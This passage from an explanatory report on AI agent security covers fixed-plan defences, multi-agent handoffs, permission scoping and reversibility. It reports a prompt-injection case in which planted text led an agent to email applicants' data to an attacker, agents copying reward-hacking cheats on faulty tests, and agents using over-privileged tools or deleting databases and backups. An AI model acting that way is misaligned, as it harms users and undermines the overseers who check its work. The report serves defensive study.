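| *AgentSys*, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Li and colleagues, tasks that need replanning | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% |

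The five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested lost an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest lost an average of 13.4 points, so better models seem to handle the restriction better, though Claude Fable 5 still lost a lot. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned readings for other machines or dates, and the fixed program continued without detecting the error. A rigid plan can therefore produce wrong answers as well as unfinished tasks.

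The zeros apply to tasks in which the agent must follow instructions that arrive from outside as it works. Every task that Li and colleagues wrote is of this kind, though plenty of routine office work is not. For example, a shop's checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the shop might then email a one-time code. These instructions are legitimate, but an agent that cannot add steps can follow them only if its plan allowed for them.

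In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it to that model lowered task completion by 13.4 points with no measured security gain. The tests used standard attacks, so they are limited evidence that the model can be trusted without CaMeL. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried.

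Other approaches lose less usefulness. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 55% of Li and colleagues' tasks, though 9% of attacks on it succeeded. For open-ended work, a form of alignment therefore preserved far more usefulness than a fixed plan did. The more flexible isolation design in *AgentSys* completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's tasks and let through 0.78% of attacks. That is a much better balance of usefulness and security than CaMeL achieved with the same model, although AgentDojo is a poor test of flexibility because so few of its tasks need replanning.

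### Bounded services or general agents?

Eric Drexler applied the idea of narrow roles to advanced AI as a whole. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that studies of superintelligence usually describe a single rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea borrowed from models of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, which he described in a 2018 talk of the same name as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". A service that translates contracts doesn't need to acquire money or keep running after the translation is finished. People could combine many such services into a very capable system without building an agent that has broad goals of its own.

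*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") objects that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which are large general models that companies adapt to many jobs. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, but the same model may now transcribe receipts and repair software. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that language models diverged from anything he had anticipated, but thinks his abstract picture fits today's AI quite well. His more recent essay series, *AI Prospects*, argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role.

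Foundation models weaken one part of his case. A purpose-built receipt reader cannot write malicious code, but a general model assigned to read receipts may well be able to. The general model's role is narrow only because the organisation withholds tools and data, so the safety comes from the workflow rather than from any lack of ability.

The more serious objection is that general agents get more done. A customer who wants to hand over a whole goal, such as organising a conference, gains more from an agent that decides its own next step than from a set of tools that each wait for instructions. The results on replanning support this. An organisation can still break the goal into bounded tasks, but if an AI does this, it may need most of the judgement that made a general agent risky. Drexler's approach remains useful because the planning AI doesn't need credentials and people can inspect its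 plan. But its alignment matters more than that of the agents doing the separate tasks.

### Handing work from one agent to the next

Splitting tools among specialised agents does not by itself seem to reduce task completion much. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams, with separate agents for email, calendar and files, for example, average task completion was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a single agent. The large losses came from holding agents to a fixed plan, so a company can narrow its agents' roles without incurring those losses.

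The weak point is the handoff between agents. In one of their experiments, a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent all ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. Someone had planted text in the database with an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator both carried out their plans correctly, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted text, in its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treated those instructions as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

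Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it means that securing each agent separately is not enough. They propose passing instructions and data through separate channels and having the software reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded, but lowered task completion on the industrial questions by a further 3.2 points on average.

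Ordinary mistakes also cross these boundaries. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, starting a fresh conversation for each request but keeping the code from earlier ones. The agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time but 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often. Lee suggests deleting a copy whose results you dislike and trying again, but this works only if somebody notices that the results are bad. Otherwise the mistake stays in the code after the copy is deleted.

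### Can one AI check another?

Separation of duties protects a company from a dishonest clerk because the second clerk is a different person, with different knowledge and interests. Two AI agents may be copies of the same model, so dividing work between them may protect less. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that if two reviewers make independent errors, the chance that both miss a problem is the product of their separate chances of missing it. If they share the same blind spots, that chance is close to the chance that a single reviewer would miss it.

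In the earlier hypothetical example, a reviewer caught half of 20 harmful actions and let ten through. A second reviewer that independently catches half would reduce the ten to five, but a copy of the first reviewer that misses the same actions would leave all ten.

Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and finds that AI judges favour models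 similar to themselves. Answering exam questions is very different from reviewing a payment, but Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same error.

Using different models helps, but their errors still overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would predict. Some of the overlap doesn't come from shared training. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model all misjudged the same teammate 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, depending on the model. Most of this excess arose because some cases were harder than others, and a different model may well find the same cases hard.

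In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more able reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than a copy of the original model.

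Reviewers are more useful when they can check work against an independent source. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents asked whether a finished piece of code was correct were right only 53% of the time. When a hidden test checked the code instead, reporting only that the work had failed and allowing one repair attempt raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Similarly, an agent that approves payments adds little protection if it reads the same supplier email as the agent that proposed them, but it adds a good deal if it compares each payment with a purchase order that the supplier cannot edit, even if both agents run on the same model.

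Dividing the work also limits what each agent can access, which helps even when reviewers have blind spots. An agent hijacked by a supplier's email cannot pay anyone if it has no payment credentials. The attacker must also use the hijacked agent to persuade whoever handles the next step to act on its request.

### How cheating spreads through a team of agents

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report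 the faulty test.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without seeing an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid gave them a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

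Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents likely took an acceptance label as permission to cheat and learned how from the code, which stayed visible even when the cheat was rejected.

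In a propose-review-execute arrangement, a reviewer can do its job almost perfectly and still fail to protect the team if other agents can read the work it rejects. Vaid did not test removing rejected work from the record, which seems an obvious remedy. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than after. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record showed that the system had accepted it.

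Handing work to a fresh agent reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on 70% of new problems. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen an empty record.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Every task was a programming problem with a test that only a cheat could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but on another problem none of the 3,055 agents did. The rates also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often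 than an OpenAI model, so a company should not assume that one developer's models are immune. It can test its own agents while they can see their teammates' graded work, and label work "accepted" only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

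## How can permissions be limited to the task at hand?

A narrow role protects an organisation only if something other than the agent enforces it, and most of that enforcement comes from permissions. Much of the technology for limiting an agent's permissions to its current task already exists, but working out which permissions a task needs is harder. In one test, software built to do this withheld a required permission in about a fifth of tasks.

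### One payment, from request to expiry

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,200. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get authority to act. Applied to this payment, their recommendations come to roughly six steps:

1. The agent signs in under its own identity. The identity shows which agent is asking and who is responsible for it, but gives it no power to pay anyone.
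2. The system turns the employee's request into a task token, a record of what she delegated that software can check. This one allows a single payment of up to $1,200 to the supplier's account within the next hour.
3. When the agent is ready to pay, it applies to a separate credential service. The service compares the proposed payment with the task token and issues a credential that works only for this payment and only for a few minutes.
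4. The payment system checks the credential, the recipient and the amount before it moves any money.
5. The credential expires, whether or not the agent has used it.
6. If the employee cancels the request or someone notices a problem, an administrator revokes the token, and the payment system rejects anything that depends on it.

The agent needs a separate identity because an agent that uses a person's login gets all of that person's permissions, which is how Amazon's Kiro agent got past a rule requiring two approvals. The separate identity must also have few permissions of its own. An agent needs a starting credential to request others, and if that credential could already move money, limiting the later ones would achieve little.

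The task token is the least developed part. OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, lets a service issue tokens with a limited scope, but the scope usually describes a kind of action. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a token that permits transfers in general when the user asked only for a transfer of $100 to Bob. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted way to express a task's purpose and limits so that a bank or an email service could enforce them. A person or program also has to translate "pay this invoice" into the token, and no later check will catch a mistake in that translation.

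The check in step 4 belongs at the payment system, where it applies to every route an agent may take, including those its designers did not have in mind. A check inside the approved payment tool does not stop an agent that finds another credential and sends its own command, as PocketOS's agent did. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common agent frameworks confuse giving an agent a tool with authorising what it does with the tool.

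If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. An agent that only looks up the supplier's bank details doesn't need permission to make payments. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a design in which the limits stay attached to the task, and agents along the chain can tighten but not loosen them. The software then allows each action, blocks it or requires confirmation.

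Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated and to be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### Instructions and off switches

Telling the agent to pay only this invoice is much easier than building a task token, and it probably helps. But the instruction reaches the model as text, along with the invoice, the supplier's emails and everything else the agent reads. The agent can lose the instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's decision to use a tool as a request that separate software must approve or reject.

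They also describe prompt injection as a failure of authorisation. A stranger who emails a company has no right to move its money, but the agent reading the email may have that right, and instructions in the email can get the agent to use it for the stranger. Computer security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Training can make an agent harder to fool, and giving it a credential that can pay only one supplier leaves an attacker with much less to gain from fooling it.

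Switching an agent off does not cancel its credentials. A payment system that uses ordinary access keys will still accept requests from anyone who holds a copy of the agent's key. Copies may remain in a log, in another program the agent was using, or with a second agent that is still running. An administrator who stops a misbehaving agent also needs to revoke its access and check for anything it had already started.

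Short-lived credentials reduce the harm when nobody remembers to revoke access. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that coding agents hold no long-lived secrets and instead get a fresh credential for each operation. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses agents that keep working after they no longer need some of their access. The system it describes removes that access from the options the agent sees and rejects any attempt to use it again. The rejection enforces the limit, since an agent may remember an option that is no longer on its list.

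An agent's access can also grow without anyone approving it. If an administrator allows an agent to read a calendar, and the software behind the calendar tool later gains an email function, the agent can do more than the administrator agreed to. Surapani and colleagues suggest a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

### A GitHub token that opens too much

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a common set-up that is very different from the payment example. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. The developer uses an older type of access token with a broad scope, so the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the developer can access.

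The developer then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools in that repository to write it. The summary doesn't require the other 38 or so tools or any other repository, but anyone who hijacked the assistant could use them. In one attack reported by researchers, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

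A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the developer's next task may be fixing broken code, which requires write permission, and the one after that may involve a different repository. If the token stays narrow, the developer has to keep approving extensions and will be tempted to grant broad access to make the requests stop.

GitHub already offers a partial solution. An organisation can register its agent as an app and issue tokens that expire after an hour and are limited to named repositories and permissions. The organisation still needs a way to choose the right permissions for each token.

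### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which lets an agent's access expand temporarily. A credential service outside the agent controls the access, and the agent can see what each extension would cost. They illustrate the idea with a developer who has 50 repositories, two of them public.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
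| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the rules | Reading and changing code in all 50 repositories, and proposing changes to public ones |
| Ceiling | Actions and combinations that the organisation forbids | Deletion, administrative changes, and combining untrusted text, private data and public writing in one session |
| Lease | The time limit on extra access | Up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
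| Budget | An allowance that the agent spends while it holds extra access | 600 units, refilling at 5 units a minute |

The cost per minute is:

cost rate = closeness to the ceiling × sum of (power of each permission × penalty for repeated requests)

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier for closeness to the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session). It is 1.5 when the session has one of the combination's three elements and 3 when it has two. The service refuses any request that would give the session all three, whatever the budget.

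Suppose the agent has to fix broken code in a public repository. The session already contains untrusted text, because anyone can write a public issue, so reading the code counts as 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, which comes to 9 units. It then asks for permission to write, which adds a second forbidden element and raises the multiplier to 3. Because this request comes soon after an earlier one, the power of writing rises from 3 to about 3.65, and the rate becomes 3 × (1 + 3.65), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes in another six minutes and gives up both permissions. The whole task comes to 9 + 84 = 93 units.

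An agent that requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would spend 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early, because the same agent would have spent only 144 if it had returned both after 12 minutes.

In a second task, an attacker has planted an instruction to collect the developer's private code and publish it. The agent requests one more private repository each minute, and the charge against its budget rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth. The budget can't cover a ninth, and when it runs out, the agent loses access to all eight. While it still has access, the agent also tries to propose a change to a public repository, which could expose the code. The service refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. It refuses again after the agent has lost access to the private code,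 because the code may still be in the agent's working memory.

So the ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the visible costs and rising prices add no guarantee of their own. An organisation could therefore adopt the ceiling and the leases without the pricing, which would be much simpler and keep the example's strongest protection.

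The proposal is untested. Its numbers are illustrative, and the two tasks come from a short simulation. The proposal also notes that an injected agent could spend the whole budget and block legitimate work, and that cancelling access takes time because services may store tokens or finish requests in progress. The most demanding assumption is that every route to the agent's tools and data passes through the credential service. This fails if the agent finds a forgotten token in a file, because the service cannot count it.

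### Can software work out what a task needs?

Companies usually assign an employee's access by role, but an agent receives its task as text, which software can read before the agent starts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small language model could choose the agent's permissions from that text.

The test used 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading the database or emailing someone outside the company. Each permission had a risk weight of 3, 2 or 1, and the weights totalled 31. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100, comparing it with an agent that always held all 15 permissions.

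| Limits applied | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits for each department | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Deciding permissions separately for each task removed about three times as much access as deciding them by department. But the percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding role limits raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely by removing two permissions that tasks required.

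The classifier already removed nearly as much access as any system properly could. By Noyan's figures, the access it left had an average weight of about 4.9 per task, of which only 0.5 was unnecessary. A perfect classifier would therefore have removed at most about 86%. The main problem was that the classifier also removed some permissions the task needed, which in practice means that an agent stops or has to ask for more.

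Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of grants, averaged over the 15 permissions, should be necessary. No version met both. The small model missed the first condition. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that Noyan gave six examples, came closer, with 11% of tasks losing a needed permission. But it granted something unnecessary on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

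A larger classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions were too coarse. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive records, and this permission accounted for 34% of the unnecessary risk. For outside email, replacing the model's judgement with a fixed list of approved recipients reduced the share of tasks losing a needed permission from 21% to 18% and made the grants more accurate. An organisation may therefore gain more from dividing its permissions more finely than from buying a better model to assign them.

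Noyan argues that the classifier doesn't need to keep up with the agent's abilities, because it judges the user's request and not the agent's behaviour. This is an advantage, but it depends on nobody having tampered with the request. If the task description includes text from a customer's email, an attacker may be able to write part of it, and Noyan expects the classifier would then grant too much access. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the test did not measure how often this would happen. This risk is the best reason to keep the role limits, which still apply when someone fools the classifier.

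Asking the agent's own model to write the permissions has similar problems. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) gave models 120 command-line tasks and asked which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. Leading models often left out access that the task needed and, in the same answer, granted access that it didn't need. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. When models first listed everything the task might use and then checked each item, success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model.

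A task can have more than one smallest set of sufficient permissions, with each set allowing different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found this in about 30% to 33% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's email, files and calendars, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, because one of them may be much safer for that organisation.

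When an agent repeats a job, a company can find out by experiment which permissions the job needs. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove one permission at a time and rerun a coding task. If the result still passes its tests, the task did not need that permission. They designed the method to detect malicious instructions that ask for too much access, but a company could use the same idea to trim the permissions of an agent that processes invoices every month. The trial has to include unusual invoices, or the company will remove a permission that the agent needs only twice a year.

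### Permissions in combination

In the GitHub attack, reading public issues was harmless on its own, as was reading private code for the developer who owned it, and publishing changes was part of the agent's normal work. The danger came from allowing all three in one session, because an attacker could write a public issue that instructed the agent to publish the private code. A reviewer who approves permissions one by one will miss this danger.

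Meta's Agents Rule of Two addresses the problem with a simple limit. In one session, an agent may have any two of the following:

- exposure to untrusted text
- access to sensitive data
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

Parkinson and colleagues use this rule in their ceiling. The rule would block some legitimate work that needs all three, such as moving private code into a public project. They would either require the owner to approve each exception or have a trusted process clean the material before a separate session publishes it. Starting a new session would not be enough if the agent loaded the same private code and untrusted text again.

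The Rule of Two is also aimed mainly at prompt injection. It allows an agent that reads no untrusted text to both access sensitive data and delete it. An overeager agent with those permissions could destroy a database, so the rule cannot replace limits on each permission.

The timing of such a rule also matters. Noyan's system included prohibited pairs, one of which stopped an agent from making web requests if it could also read uploaded files. When Noyan switched off the task classifier and applied the pairs to everything a department might use, the pairs blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks. Across all departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks never needed both halves of the pair. Noyan recommends blocking one half only after an agent has used the other, but this version is untested.

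With several agents, no single agent needs to hold the dangerous combination of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) identifies two ways a list of each agent's permissions can be misleading. One is gatekeeping, where an agent cannot read a sensitive file but can approve someone else's access to it. The other is composition, where an agent can influence what a second agent does and so benefit from permissions it lacks.

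In one of Parisel's invented examples, one agent requests the release of a restricted item and another decides whether to release it. The requesting agent cannot approve its own request, but it can write to the queue of evidence that the deciding agent reads. It can therefore influence the decision even though the company has formally separated the two duties.

Parisel's method searches for such paths. It draws a link between two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can send each other messages, and if the resources they control are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources is:

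distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth, in the organisation's chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and the multiplier runs from 1 to 2. The requester writes a finance report, and the decision-maker reads an engineering policy. The smallest unit containing both documents is the operations division, at depth 1, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. For two equally sensitive resources in the same finance team, at depth 3, the distance is 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014. The company chooses the threshold above which a link counts. In the example it is 0.219, just low enough to include the path from requester to decision-maker.

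The search for indirect influence is the most useful part of the theory, and a company with a few agents could do it on a whiteboard. The distance formula is harder to defend because Parisel has not tested it on a real organisation. It also puts reading a database and deleting it at zero distance apart, since both actions concern the same resource. A link shows only that influence is possible. In a company where most agents can message one another, the method could flag too many links for anyone to review properly.

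### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

Limiting permissions would matter less if agents chose the least powerful tool sufficient for each task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three ordinary tools can make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. Three more powerful tools can also make it, for instance by writing directly to the database or by using master credentials to update every company directory at once. The ordinary tools are sufficient, but each fails with a temporary error the first time the agent tries it.

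Six of 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. These models are all older now, and the gap between them suggests that newer ones may do better, but a company would have to test the model it uses.

Agents were much less careful after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios when nothing had failed, but in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and 35 after two failed. A company that tests an agent only while its tools are working will underestimate how often it does this.

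General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Another model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests is apparently a different skill from choosing low-privilege tools for harmless work. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

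Labels are a simpler remedy. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios to test part of the elastic proposal. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce any restrictions. The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes in the same form about response times had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

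With most models, though, the notes mainly led agents to try all the ordinary tools before using powerful ones. Yang and colleagues don't count those later uses, although the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt, so their rates understate how often agents use powerful tools unnecessarily. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better, but at best it raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. If an agent never needs the master credentials, the company should remove that tool from the agent's list and block that access at the directory itself.

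### Who has to set the limits?

The report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus divides responsibility for limiting permissions among agent developers, the organisations that deploy agents and the cloud platforms that run them. Developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and decide which actions are never allowed. They should also add checks that run before the agent uses a tool, and limit how often it can do so. Deploying organisations should adapt the limits to their own work, decide when an agent must get new authorisation, and make sure it doesn't have excessive control over the computer it runs on. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

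Whoever controls the product is responsible for isolating the agent. A developer that sells a finished agent service has to isolate it. If a company downloads an open-source agent and runs it on an employee's laptop, the responsibility lies with the company and its cloud provider, if it has one. Many users of open-source agents may not realise that they have this responsibility.

The division is sensible, but it leaves out the services agents act on, such as the payment system or GitHub. A company cannot issue a token for one payment if its bank offers only tokens that cover all payments. The dispute between PocketOS and Railway was partly about this problem.

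## Which actions can be made reversible, and how?

An agent with the right permissions can still make mistakes within its job. An organisation can make most changes to its own files and databases reversible by holding them as drafts, taking snapshots or delaying deletions. It can't take back information that has already reached someone else, so it has to check outgoing information before the agent sends it.

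### Four kinds of action

| Kind | Example | What the organisation can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Undone at no cost | Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Restore the earlier version |
| Undone within a time window | A deletion that takes effect after 48 hours | Cancel it before the deadline |
| Offset but not undone | Charging a customer by mistake | Refund the money, though the customer may have missed a rent payment meanwhile |
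| Permanent | Disclosing private data or signing a contract | Limit the consequences, or ask the other party for a release |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts actions in a similar way, points out that once an agent has acted, a better model cannot reduce the unavoidable burden of reversing the action. The organisation has to arrange for reversal in advance.

How reversible an action is depends on the surrounding system as much as on the action. Deleting a file is easy to undo if a backup exists but permanent if it was the only copy. PocketOS's provider offered an undo window for deletions through its dashboard but not through its API. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and found that reopening them restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

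They set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An activity log may satisfy only the first condition.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use, 62% as changing nothing and 21% as irreversible. Irreversible tools probably account for much less than 21% of actual use, since Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agent actions irreversible. The ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count side effects such as notifications. A company that labels its own tools will probably have similar disagreements.

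### Staging and snapshots

With staging, an email can wait in a drafts folder or a payment in a queue until someone releases it. In OpenAI's coding example, the agent puts its bug fix in a draft pull request, a proposal that leaves the main code unchanged until someone accepts it.

Staging is harder when an agent runs a series of commands, because each may depend on files that the last one changed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe YoloFS, a file system that deals with this as follows:

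1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the original and stores the change separately.
2. The agent sees the files as if its changes had gone through, so it can continue working.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot apply them itself.

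Git, the most common version control system, offers weaker protection. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and it doesn't track files outside the project.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a clean-up script that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, where it stopped to ask the user. With YoloFS, Claude Code found and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as normal, such as when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the researchers did not test whether real users would.

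The protection had little downside. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced average user interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and it slowed file reads and writes by at most about 2%.

A snapshot also lets a separate model judge a command by its effects. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which it will delete. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, gives the reviewing model a report of what changed, and then keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

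Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 coding tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six other approval systems. When the researchers hid the damage inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. However, it runs commands with the network switched off, because restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left. Work that needs to send data out would require another safeguard.

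A snapshot is useful only if something triggers the rollback. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores the earlier state only when a command returns an error code. A command that successfully deletes the wrong folder returns no error, so the system would keep the deletion and discard the snapshot.

The snapshot must also cover everything that has to stay consistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring files without restoring the memory of running programs can leave those programs relying on files that no longer exist. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested rollbacks that restored both the agent's conversation and its tools to the start of the interrupted step. After tool failures late in a task, agents completed 27 of 30 goals with one version of rollback and 29 with another. The first used about 20% less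 energy per completed goal than a comparable restart from the beginning.

### Delays, backups and gradual release

With delayed deletion, the system hides the data immediately, notifies the owner, and erases the data only after a waiting period. The delay has to cover every way of deleting the data, and the agent must not be able to shorten it or erase the hidden data early.

Backups protect against changes that nobody staged or delayed. They should be kept in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, since PocketOS's agent deleted the customer's own backups along with the database. They also need to be recent, because restoring a backup loses everything added since it was made. A company should practise restoring its backups before it relies on them.

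Many agent users seem to lack such copies. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report losses they could not repair, so the true share of unrecoverable cases is probably lower.

Gradual release limits how many people a bad change can affect. Suppose an agent changes the checkout page of a shop with 100,000 customers a day. The release system first shows the new page to 1% of them and compares their failed payments with everyone else's. If failures rise above a set threshold, the system restores the old page automatically. Otherwise it extends the change to 10% and then to everyone. A fault caught after an hour would affect about 42 customers, compared with about 4,200 under a full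 release.

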